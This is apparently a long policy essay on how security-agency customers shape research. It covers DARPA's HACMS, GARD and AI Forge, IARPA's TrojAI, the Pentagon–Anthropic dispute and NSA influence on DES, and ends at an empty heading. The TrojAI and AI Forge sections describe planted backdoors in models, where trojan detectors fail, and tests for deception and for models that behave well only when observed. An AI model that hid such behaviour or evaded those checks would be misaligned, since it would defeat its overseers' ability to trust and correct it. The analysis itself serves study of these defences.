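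Fuchs studied only one of several DARPA offices, and chip research is unusually close to industry. Her interviews centered on people involved in the four technologies, so they provide less information about researchers whose proposals DARPA rejected. Her findings make it hard to argue that DARPA had stopped working in its old way, but they don't show that its choice of research was unaffected.

### After Tether

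Tether left in 2009, and his successor, Regina Dugan, made repairing relations with universities an early priority. According to Fuchs, DARPA had changed direction before, putting scientific merit ahead of immediate military use in the early 1960s, demanding concrete deliverables in the mid-1970s and favoring basic research again in the 1990s. The agency's basic structure survived each change, so structure alone cannot protect long-term research. Such research also depends heavily on the director and on how much the military needs at the time.

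Nobody has shown that the shift did lasting damage to computer science. The National Science Foundation funded more of the field, but its computing directorate approved only 16% of proposals in 2004, about half the rate of a few years earlier. DARPA's withdrawal was one cause, but leading departments had also increased their faculty by 27% in four years, and the committee's staff could not separate the two effects. Wulf estimated that American universities were producing perhaps twenty new PhDs a year in computer security. That was still very few, but the number had risen from seven in 2001 while DARPA was withdrawing from the field.

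David Patterson's experience shows why it would be hard to detect a loss of good ideas. In about 2004 Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked DARPA to fund research on using machine learning to make large computer systems more reliable. DARPA and the National Science Foundation both rejected the proposal. Google, Microsoft and Sun then each agreed to pay $500,000 a year for five years, so the research went ahead with its likely users as sponsors. The companies would hear the results first, but Patterson would publish openly and expected them not to direct the work. Few other researchers could have raised money this way. Peter Freeman, who ran the foundation's computing directorate, said there was little industry money beyond Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and a few others. If good ideas were lost, it was probably at less famous universities, where researchers with rejected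 proposals were less likely to find another sponsor or receive press coverage.

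## Software and AI assurance at DARPA and IARPA: HACMS, GARD and TrojAI

The main benefit of successful assurance research is a failure that never happens. Such failures are hard to identify, just as Wulf found it hard to identify inventions that never got made. A military program office can see what it spends on prevention but not the attack or accident it avoided. Much alignment research has the same problem, because a developer that keeps a model from deceiving its users cannot point to an incident it prevented.

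Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office before moving to ARIA, spent years trying to persuade the Pentagon to focus on preventing cyberattacks. Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025) reports her mocking the usual reasoning that because no hack has yet seriously harmed national security, none will. Albon reports that she also told an audience the department suffered from "learned helplessness", paying billions of dollars to repair software after attacks because officials didn't believe they could prevent them. A slide in DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) puts the department's direct spending on cybersecurity at $6.6 billion a year. That figure indicates the size of the problem, but not how much any one program office would save through prevention.

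DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), have run three programs that show how publicly funded research on software and AI assurance fares.

| Program | Dates | Aim | Intended users | Known adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA) | 2012 to 2016, with a final demonstration in 2017 | Make vehicle software resistant to remote intrusion | Military services and their contractors, plus civilian companies | Trials on several military systems, limited routine use |
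| GARD (DARPA) | Announced in 2019, ended in 2024 | Defend AI against inputs designed to fool it | Defense Department and outside researchers | The Pentagon's AI office received tools |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Announced in 2019, research from 2020 to 2024 | Detect and remove hidden behavior planted in AI models | Intelligence agencies | Outside researchers used its data |

### How HACMS protected a drone

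Hackers often get into a computer through programming errors. Testing can find some of these errors, but nobody can test every possible input. Researchers in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) used formal methods to prove that certain errors were absent.

The HACMS researchers first specified exactly what the software must do, for example that a drone must ignore any command without valid credentials. They then wrote the code in a restricted programming language that rules out common mistakes, and wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code met the specification. They isolated the unproved software so that an intruder who got into it could not reach the flight controls.

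seL4, the small core of an operating system, separated programs by controlling what each could reach. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof has about 480,000. Its developers needed two person-years to design and write it and eleven more to prove it correct. Because proofs take so much work, engineers have to choose carefully which parts of a system to prove.

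HACMS had three 18-month phases. At the start, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks with a hobbyist's quadcopter, including its source code and documents, and they took control of it in flight. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, and the hackers failed to break in during another six weeks.

In the next, harder test, DARPA gave the hackers full control of the software that ran the quadcopter's camera, as if they had already broken in. They destroyed that software during a flight but could not affect how the quadcopter flew. They also could not escape from the equivalent part of Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a crew. DARPA's *HACMS* says the agency was confident enough to repeat the attack with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

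These results are impressive, especially because the same hackers had succeeded before the changes. But the tests excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. An enemy could still jam the radio. A proof also covers only what is written into it. CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, had a proof of correctness, yet testers found errors in parts the proof did not cover. Fisher and colleagues note that even for a program as small as seL4, nobody can state concisely what "correct" means.

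The intended users changed the research and seem to have improved it. In the second phase, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter to resemble the helicopter, with two processors and some old, unproved software, because people who build military systems can rarely replace everything. This work showed that engineers can protect an old system by isolating its weak parts, which was probably the program's most useful finding.

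DARPA kept part of HACMS open by pairing each restricted military vehicle with an open one. Everyone in the program could work on the quadcopter, and the researchers released its new code under an open-source license. Only people with ties to the helicopter's makers could apply the methods to the helicopter. Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security* reported that DARPA had intended from the start to distribute the tools to both commercial and defense users.

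### The long wait for military adoption

During the last phase, HACMS researchers worked with military programs on ground robots, self-driving trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which tools might help, but only some included a working demonstration. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs. Companies would then have to learn the methods and could reuse them in civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

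In November 2024, DARPA's Information Innovation Office was still listing a change in policy to require higher assurance, "or at least a gold star", among its aims. In July 2024 the Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, flew in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter and then asked how to stop hackers from turning such machines against their owners. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, which had produced much of the answer seven years earlier. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article by an Army adviser to DARPA's director and two colleagues, recounts this exchange and describes the successes with formal methods as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

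Weak demand is part of the explanation. Program offices plan their budgets three years ahead, and proofs cost money up front. The companies that write the software seldom pay for the damage when it fails. Fisher and colleagues thought proofs might become a very good investment if those companies had to pay.

The tools of 2017 were not ready for most buyers. The most powerful ones needed people with doctorates, and a 2006 estimate put the number of experts worldwide below 5,000. HACMS researchers also advised against trying to prove existing code correct, because writing the code and the proof together is much easier, and the services own enormous amounts of existing code. DARPA's officials tend to stress a lack of demand, and in 2025 Fisher compared the defense industry to a homeowner who has locks and chooses not to use them. But the programs DARPA has funded since then suggest that unwillingness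 was not the only obstacle. One is meant to repair old software whose source code is lost, another to modernize large old systems, and a third, PROVERS, to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

Civilian companies adopted less demanding methods sooner. Facebook built a tool that checks each change to its apps in under ten minutes, but it proves only that a few kinds of error are absent. At Amazon, an engineer persuaded colleagues to try formal methods by calling them "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". Both examples suggest that users will accept weaker guarantees in exchange for speed, although neither company was using a HACMS product.

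DARPA now makes a similar appeal to the services. Under its Resilient Software Systems Capstone, which began in 2024, DARPA and each service jointly pay to apply the tools to a system already in use. The Air Force went first and chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), testing after a typical software upgrade to an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and the new tools should allow some of that work to be done earlier. The Air Force engineer quoted in the announcement talked mostly about getting software into the field faster.

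This is a sensible way to sell prevention, because a program office can measure time saved. It also carries some risk of drift toward capability, since a service that buys the tools to save time has less reason to pay for proofs that only make a system safer. But DARPA also plans to measure resilience, along with cost, time and the expertise required. Under a smaller companion scheme, hackers will attack each system before and after the changes, as they did in HACMS. Such tests are probably the best available way to show customers the value of prevention, because they can see an attack succeed before the changes and fail afterward.

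The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it presented low technical and cultural barriers, so success there would be weak evidence that harder systems can be verified too. The Reaper's remaining service life has also shortened. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the United States lost dozens of the drones in its war with Iran, and that the Air Force wants large numbers of a cheaper successor soon. Officials may see little point in verifying the software of a drone they expect to lose. But one proof can cover every copy of the software, so the cost per drone would be low.

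Each Capstone project should last about two years, so the Reaper work will probably not finish before mid-2027. DARPA had posted no results on its program page by April 2026. At a meeting in June 2025, DARPA's deputy director called that day "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", according to Military Embedded Systems. Eleven months later, in *Approaches for Software Resilience and Assurance via Formal Methods* (2026), DARPA asked companies and universities for ideas that would fit the services' needs and costs.

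### GARD's open tools

Small changes to an image, or a sticker on an object, can cause image-recognition software to misidentify what it sees. Most defenses worked only against attacks their designers knew about. DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find more general defenses. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the program's teams in a four-year project that Intel (2020) described as worth several million dollars. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the whole program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work would be over.

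When GARD began, DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with a self-driving car that mistook an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. Five years later Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that ran GARD, talked about software that mistook a tank for a school bus. The change of example is weak evidence that the research itself shifted toward defense, and the tools the researchers released were not specific to tanks.

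Those tools included Armory, a platform for repeatedly testing defenses against known attacks. GARD's researchers also improved an existing software library for attacking and defending AI models. ExecutiveGov (2021) lists a public set of test images among the releases. Bruce Draper, the program manager, told MeriTalk that cryptography had improved because its researchers let others try to break their work. DARPA's director had taken nearly the opposite view in 2005, when the agency kept its defense against the Slammer worm secret.

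The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022, three years after announcing GARD and too late for the office to influence the original research question. By March 2024 the office had received some of GARD's tools and could adapt them for military use. Researchers at Google had helped develop some of the underlying algorithms, and anyone could use the open versions, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

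Turek called GARD's defenses state of the art, but he gave no figures for how well they worked or how many military systems used them. Handing tools to a central office is also easier than getting the people who run a particular weapon to adopt them. Turek said that DARPA usually works very early in the research pipeline, so it is hard to tell whether GARD's tools lacked users or were unfinished when the funding ended.

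SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a newer DARPA program in the same field, has a more explicitly military purpose. It will use teams of attackers to assess new military systems, and Mills and colleagues urge the Army to help guide it. The customer's influence may therefore have grown from one program to the next rather than within a single program. But testing real systems is also the obvious next step after building general tools, and DARPA might have taken it without any pressure.

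### TrojAI and hidden behavior in models

TrojAI was the closest of the three to alignment research. A trojan here is behavior planted in an AI model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the model's input. Alignment researchers worry that a model might also acquire hidden behavior during training without anyone intending it. Planted behavior is easier to study because the experimenters know which models have it and can measure a detector's accuracy.

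*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scoring worked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, and other evaluators trained collections of models, some clean and some tampered with. Research teams built detectors and submitted them as sealed software, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, game-playing agents and software that detects malware, and the program added large language models in April 2024.

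The teams settled on two main methods. One is to search a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for statistical anomalies. This is fast but works poorly on large models. The other is to work backward to reconstruct the trigger. This takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

Detectors that scored perfectly on one set of models did not always do well on another. On the scale the evaluators used, 1 means that a detector separates tampered models from clean ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Four teams scored 1 in the April 2024 round. The evaluators then tried those teams' detectors on twelve language models in which the planted behavior appeared less reliably, and the worst score was close to 0.5. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar change had made little difference in an earlier round on question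 answering.

The evaluators also tested probes, which are simple measurements of a language model's internal activity that indicate whether the planted behavior is active. Probes averaged about 0.94 on the same scale, but building them required examples containing the trigger, which somebody inspecting a suspicious model would not have.

Two other problems would matter to any user. First, clean models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can flag these as tampering. These false alarms may have some value, since Reese and colleagues found that the same detection methods can help uncover ordinary safety flaws. Second, removing a trojan was harder than finding one. The teams could weaken the planted behavior, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

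The intelligence agencies' needs affected what TrojAI studied. IARPA concentrated on inspecting finished models because organizations often get models from outsiders and cannot see how they were trained. It mostly left out methods for checking training data, which an AI developer could use. In 2022 IARPA extended the program from detecting tampered models to repairing them, partly because throwing away an expensive model is impractical. This was a modest shift toward the agencies' convenience, since repair would let them use a model they would otherwise have to reject. The work remained useful to civilians, including auditors, who often have the same lack of access.

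IARPA also published the datasets, and NIST ran a public leaderboard where outside teams could submit detectors. Fewer outsiders took part than the organizers had hoped. Reese and colleagues say the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, though that is the program team's own judgment.

The final report's discussion of commercial and governmental impact names no agency or company that uses a TrojAI detector. An intelligence agency might keep such use secret, but the evidence points more to immature technology than to a lack of demand. The program did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters (weights), and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. Weak demand is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the Pentagon is now putting developers' models on its classified networks and security agencies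 are the intended customers of AI Forge, a newer alignment research program.

Delay is a bigger problem for TrojAI's research than it was for HACMS's. Hackers at a security conference still could not break into the HACMS quadcopter years after its researchers had finished, so a military service that adopts those methods late can still benefit from them. By the time IARPA published TrojAI's final report in January 2026, developers were selling models far larger than any its teams had tested. A program office that budgets three years ahead could easily pay for a trojan detector that is out of date when it arrives.

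## AI Forge: alignment research with security agencies as the customer

AI Forge, which DARPA announced in June 2026, may avoid some of the delay that made TrojAI's detectors outdated. Its projects last twelve months, and DARPA plans to revise the list of research problems every six months. Most of the work would be familiar to an AI developer's safety team, though DARPA seldom calls it alignment research. The expected users are military and intelligence agencies and the developers that sell to them.

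### From the AI Action Plan to a list of problems

The White House chose the program's three subjects. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told DARPA to lead a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Control here means keeping a model's behavior within set limits and correcting it when it strays. Adversarial robustness, which was also GARD's subject, is a model's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. The White House also named two civilian partners for DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is an AI testing center at NIST that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

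In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop to turn these subjects into specific problems. Eight AI companies took part, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies and other government officials. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants, the participants agreed on the problems. The guide lists no universities among them, although universities will do the research. The arrangement is close to Rothschild's scheme of customer and contractor.

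The workshop was probably the program's best opportunity for customer pull. A problem that mattered mainly to hospitals or courts had no obvious advocate there, and a company could object to a problem that might embarrass it. The published list includes only the problems participants agreed on, so outsiders can't tell whether any were left out for either reason.

DARPA published the list of fifteen challenges, five for each subject, on June 1. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information released the same day, asked universities to describe their research, their partnerships with defense companies, and their record of getting technology adopted. It also asked whether they could handle classified work, although AI Forge's own projects are unclassified basic research. GAO had earlier complained that DARPA neglected getting its technology adopted, but here the agency asked about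 adoption before any university had proposed a project. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

### The Governing Council

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. According to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge. A Governing Council picks the teams that will present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", chooses the winners and watches them demonstrate their results at the end of the projects.

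*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), the program manager's slides for an August conference, gives the fullest description of the council. The slides show DARPA as the lead and NSF as co-lead, joined by a Scientific Advisory Board of AI companies and a National Security Advisory Board. They don't name the companies or the individual members, or make clear whether the two boards vote or only advise.

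Most of the program's government sponsors are security agencies. GovSignals lists thirteen sponsors, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and IARPA, and only NSF and CAISI are civilian. NSF also offsets the security agencies' influence less than its reputation for basic science might suggest, because the directorate behind AI Forge exists to advance American competitiveness. The directorate's head, Erwin Gianchandani, said in NSF's announcement that the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security and, ultimately, all Americans. CAISI, whose work is closest to safety testing, does not appear in Marge's diagram of the council.

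The AI companies are customers too. They are expected to supply computing time, access to their models and technical advice. In return they get early software, possible recruits and help with security clearances for their facilities. DARPA also tells them that taking part will expand their "national security credibility". Many of DARPA's products took a similar industrial path in the 1990s.

It also puts the companies in the position that worried Christopher Addison in 1919. They will advise on, and perhaps help choose, research into the faults of their own products. University teams will find it hard to do this research without them, since the project budgets do not cover computing and few universities could train a comparable model. However, the military agencies on the other board are buying these models and have good reason to want the faults found. A council of buyers and sellers is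 probably better for safety research than one of sellers alone, but it will be least useful when a fault harms people who are neither.

### Money, time and publication

DARPA's request for information mentioned projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. In the first cycle, Riverside Research limited each award to $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. Even ten at that limit would cost $15 million a year, so over three or four years AI Forge would be about the size of an ordinary DARPA program.

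Twelve months is very short for basic research. An AI Forge project will end at about the time Tony Tether would have held his first review. Short projects make sense in a field where models change so quickly, and they suit researchers who want to build a tool and test it. They are a poor fit for theory, because a team whose idea needs three years of work would have to compete again each year, and its idea would have to match the challenges listed that year.

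AI Forge's rules on foreign researchers are looser than some that DARPA imposed after 2001. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Others may work on one, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit identity documents and a written justification and obtain approval before the pitch stage. Only US universities and military academies may apply, so an alignment group in Britain or Canada cannot lead a project.

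AI Forge is most generous about publication. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code. Deborah Estrin's group at UCLA discovered that a written rule is no guarantee, but if DARPA follows this one, a hospital or a foreign regulator could use a tool that AI Forge funded for the Navy. Open licensing doesn't help projects that the council never chose.

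By late August 2026, the first cycle had closed to applicants, and GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Neither DARPA nor Riverside Research appears to have announced any awards by early December, so the list of challenges is still the best evidence of what the customers want.

### Sorting the fifteen challenges

The table sorts the challenges by who has the problem and what solving it would mainly achieve. Several could reasonably go elsewhere.

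| Kind of problem | Number | Challenges | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems any AI developer has | 11 | Finding the causes of a model's behavior; tracing failures that emerge over many steps; automating explanations; explaining what agents do; all five control challenges; coping with corrupted training data; resisting attackers who adapt | Companies that sell chatbots and agents already face all of these |
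| Problems specific to military use | 2 | Keeping a group of agents working after an enemy has taken over some of them; robustness benchmarks for certifying national security systems | Civilian versions exist, but DARPA sets the goals in terms of missions and military approval |
| Work that mainly extends capability | 2 | Securing models that keep learning while in use; evaluating AI that does scientific research | Success would mainly let people use AI for more things |

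Eleven of the fifteen challenges would make sense in a civilian program. Two of the five control challenges mention missions in their central questions, but counting those two as military would still leave nine civilian ones. This suggests that security agencies have not limited the research agenda to weapons problems.

The list doesn't fit DARPA's justification for the program well. DARPA argues in the guide that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, and according to one of Marge's slides, the market "will not solve this organically". But a bank that deploys AI agents also wants to know why they fail and whether an attacker can take them over. DARPA is probably right that companies spend too little on some of these problems, since a developer gains little from a test that might delay a sale. That is a reason for public funding in general,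 though, and it is hardly stronger because the military has the same problem.

The two capability challenges are harder to judge. Most of the challenge on scientific research concerns how people can check results that are beyond their own expertise, a problem alignment researchers also face in supervising very capable models. But DARPA also wants the work to "advance AI systems" that can plan and carry out studies, which sounds like capability research. A team could satisfy this challenge by doing excellent safety research or very little of it.

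The challenge on continual learning gives the researchers less choice. A model that keeps learning in use can change after it has passed its safety tests, and an enemy could corrupt it by feeding it false data. The main safety question is whether anyone should use such a model in a weapon or a command system at all. DARPA has answered that question before the research begins. Its guide "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", because retraining a model periodically is too slow when conditions change quickly, and seeks only research on how to secure it. DARPA may be right about retraining, and if the services are going to use such models anyway, somebody should work on securing them. But researchers who concluded that the risks were too great would have nothing to propose under this challenge.

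### "Mission effectiveness" and "operator intent"

The customers' assumptions also affect the general challenges. One control challenge is to find limits on AI agents that guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", and another is to find a way to correct agents without degrading "mission performance". Commercial developers make a similar demand when they want a safety measure that does not slow down the product. DARPA acknowledges in its guide that real systems involve trade-offs, but in its central questions it asks for safety that does not compromise the mission.

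This matters most when the council compares results. Suppose one team's safeguard catches 99% of an agent's harmful actions but makes it pause before each important step, while another team's catches 95% with no delay. A hospital might well prefer the first, but a military service would be tempted by the second if it needs agents to act faster than people can supervise them, which the guide treats as a requirement of national security. Both teams would be doing safety research, but the customer would still have influenced which method was chosen.

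*AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's announcement of the program, states its central hypothesis that research in these areas can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. Faster adoption is a peculiar measure of success for safety research, because better evidence about a model should sometimes lead an agency not to adopt it. By this measure, that outcome would be a failure, or at least not a success.

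The most important premise is that an AI should follow its operator's wishes. DARPA defines control as building systems that "reliably execute human intent", but the detailed challenges refer repeatedly to "operator intent", and the guide describes misalignment as a gap between an agent's learned goals and what its operator intends. By that definition, a model that carries out an operator's unlawful order as intended is aligned. None of the fifteen challenges covers what a model should do when its operator is acting wrongly.

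Much civilian alignment research has the same gap, since the goal of getting a model to do what people intend doesn't specify which people. Civilian research also shares most of its technical problems with AI Forge. DARPA's guide discusses goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but produces the wrong behavior in a new situation. It calls for tests for deception, evaluations that still work when a model has learned to recognize that it is being tested, and estimates of rare catastrophic failures rather than average performance. It also warns that automated explanations of a model's reasoning may be fluent but false, leading people to trust the model too much.

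Any of this research could help a civilian developer or regulator as much as a military service. A test that detects when a model behaves well only under observation would work much the same way regardless of who funded it. Models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure, another of DARPA's aims, would be safer for almost any user. The military is therefore more likely to influence the measures and test data than the basic questions. The guide requires "mission-relevant benchmarks" for interpretability, and the agencies will supply data from their operations. A tool that does well on such data may need more testing before a hospital could rely on it.

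### The second list

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, in place of the original fifteen. They fall under the three original headings and a new one, "AI Assurance". DARPA revised the list before any first-cycle project could have finished, so the changes must reflect the sponsors' opinions or developments in AI rather than AI Forge's own results. The site gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule.

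The new list puts less emphasis on capability in some ways. Continual learning no longer has its own challenge, although it could come under another. The work on scientific AI is now about verifying the results of systems that exceed human expertise, and the list does not mention advancing those systems. A new challenge covers how to control AI that does research and development by itself. This is close to a central worry of civilian alignment researchers, that AI systems will soon do much of the work of building their successors.

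The military language, however, is more prominent. The guiding questions for three of the four headings mention missions. The control question is whether people can keep authority over agents "as mission objectives change", and the robustness question is about preserving "mission capability" against adaptive adversaries. Together these changes suggest slightly less drift toward capability and slightly more toward defense. But they are only changes to headings and short questions, and the projects the council funds will be much better evidence.

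### The argument over AICRAFT

Alignment researchers were already arguing about whether to accept a military customer before AI Forge asked universities for anything. In early 2026 the company AE Studio invited applications for AICRAFT, a small DARPA-funded alignment project. It planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would work about four hours in total and receive $1,000, while the engineers would spend at least sixty hours testing the researchers' ideas. DARPA might then extend the most promising project by three months. AE Studio thought that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and that ordinary machine-learning engineers could do much of the testing.

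AE Studio advertised AICRAFT on an online forum popular with alignment researchers and argued that the military's needs would force progress on alignment. Its reasoning was that an army cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, so the Department of War has both a reason and a budget to solve these problems. The company hoped that if the pilot projects went well, the government might fund alignment research on a scale that private donors could not match.

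One critic replied that militaries were about the worst possible users of this research, because they build AI that is dangerous by design and alignment would let them build more dangerous systems while keeping control of them. The critic compared AE Studio to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The critic wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, including respect for peace and the law, and did not consider obedience to a military a form of safety.

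Defenders of the project answered that DARPA was paying for basic science, in the same budget category as NSF's grants. They also argued that the military would build AI with or without alignment researchers' help, and would only end up with worse systems if they stayed away. They thought the critic's remarks on moral principles expressed a wish but offered no technical method.

The last of these answers is too dismissive, since developers already train models to refuse some requests. The budget category is also a weak answer, because it describes how far the research is from use, while the critic objected to who would use it. The claim that the military will go ahead anyway is stronger, because the Pentagon has already signed agreements with almost all the leading developers. But those developers train the models, so how well military systems are aligned depends much more on them than on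 whether six researchers join a DARPA pilot.

AI Forge's list gives some support to AE Studio's main argument. It includes deception and misgeneralized goals because military customers fear them too. But the history of HACMS suggests that a military need can get research funded without getting the results widely adopted.

The agencies' need also covers only part of the alignment problem. A commander has good reason to pay for a model that won't deceive its operator, but less reason to pay for protecting people the operator might harm. Another participant in the discussion asked whether DARPA wanted more reliable versions of today's models or ways to align far more capable ones. AE Studio replied that it welcomed all kinds of ideas. It could act on that because it was choosing the six pilots, but DARPA would decide which work continued.

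The critic was right that obedience is not enough for safety, but refusing all military money would be too broad a response. A method for detecting hidden goals in a model is useful to anyone who wants to know whether it is honest, including people who want to stop a military from deploying the model. The objection is stronger against work that mainly makes a weapon reliable enough to use.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

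While AE Studio was recruiting, the Department of War was in a dispute with Anthropic over who may limit how military operators use AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

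Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in a later court opinion. In January 2026, the month of the AI Forge workshop, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

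Anthropic explained its two limits by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The kind of research AI Forge funds could weaken the first objection. If a university team found a way to make models dependable in combat, Anthropic would have to accept that use or find another reason to refuse it. Greater reliability would not answer the second objection, and it would make surveillance more effective.

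Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who found the argument persuasive and warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Yet AI Forge wants models to stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. The two positions are consistent if the operator always makes the final decision. AI Forge intends a model to pause when it is unsure what the operator wants, while the department considers a model defective if it stops because its developer has forbidden the task.

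The department has a reasonable case. Elected officials and the courts answer to the public in a way that a company's management does not, and a military can't easily make plans that depend on a supplier that might object to a lawful mission. Anthropic argues that some lawful uses may still be unsafe or wrong. Better alignment research cannot settle this dispute, which is about who should have authority over the model, but AI Forge's definition of misalignment favors the operator.

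Hegseth issued the two designations under different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the claim of retaliation. The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them.

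On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

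The dispute was about a contract, and nothing suggests that DARPA's researchers were involved or that AI Forge's list changed as a result. It could still affect the program through the companies on the council. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. A developer that sells to the Pentagon now has a strong reason not to propose research into when a model should refuse its operator.

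## NIST and the NSA: a security agency's influence on civilian standards

A security agency can influence civilian research without being a customer. The National Security Agency (NSA) has done so in cryptography since the 1970s, as an adviser. The NSA protects the US government's communications and breaks into those of foreign governments. It also advises NIST, which writes the encryption standards for unclassified federal data. The NSA has good reason to want these standards to be strong, but it also has some reason to want them weak, because banks, software companies and other governments use them too.

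### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted the most promising design the following year. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the cipher. According to a declassified NSA history, some of the agency's staff opposed helping because a good public cipher could spread to foreign governments and criminals.

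The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the tables that scramble the data, but it also tried to persuade the company to shorten the secret key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise left 1/256 as many as IBM's 64 bits. In 1977, the year the bureau published the Data Encryption Standard, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. Few organizations other than intelligence agencies would have paid for such a machine.

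Outside cryptographers were also suspicious of the tables, because neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen them. The explanation emerged in the 1990s, after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes in a message affect its encrypted form. The standard resisted it surprisingly well, and slightly different tables would have made the standard much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

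People still disagree about how much credit the NSA deserves for the tables. According to its own history, it helped strengthen them, while a Senate committee concluded in 1978 that its help with them had been indirect. Either way, users got better tables than public researchers knew how to design, but for more than fifteen years they couldn't tell whether the secrecy concealed an improvement or a planted weakness.

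The short key became a practical problem as computers got cheaper. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a key in 56 hours. NIST had already begun an international competition for a replacement, in which cryptographers tried to break one another's published designs. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher designed by two Belgians, and it is still in general use.

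### Dual_EC_DRBG

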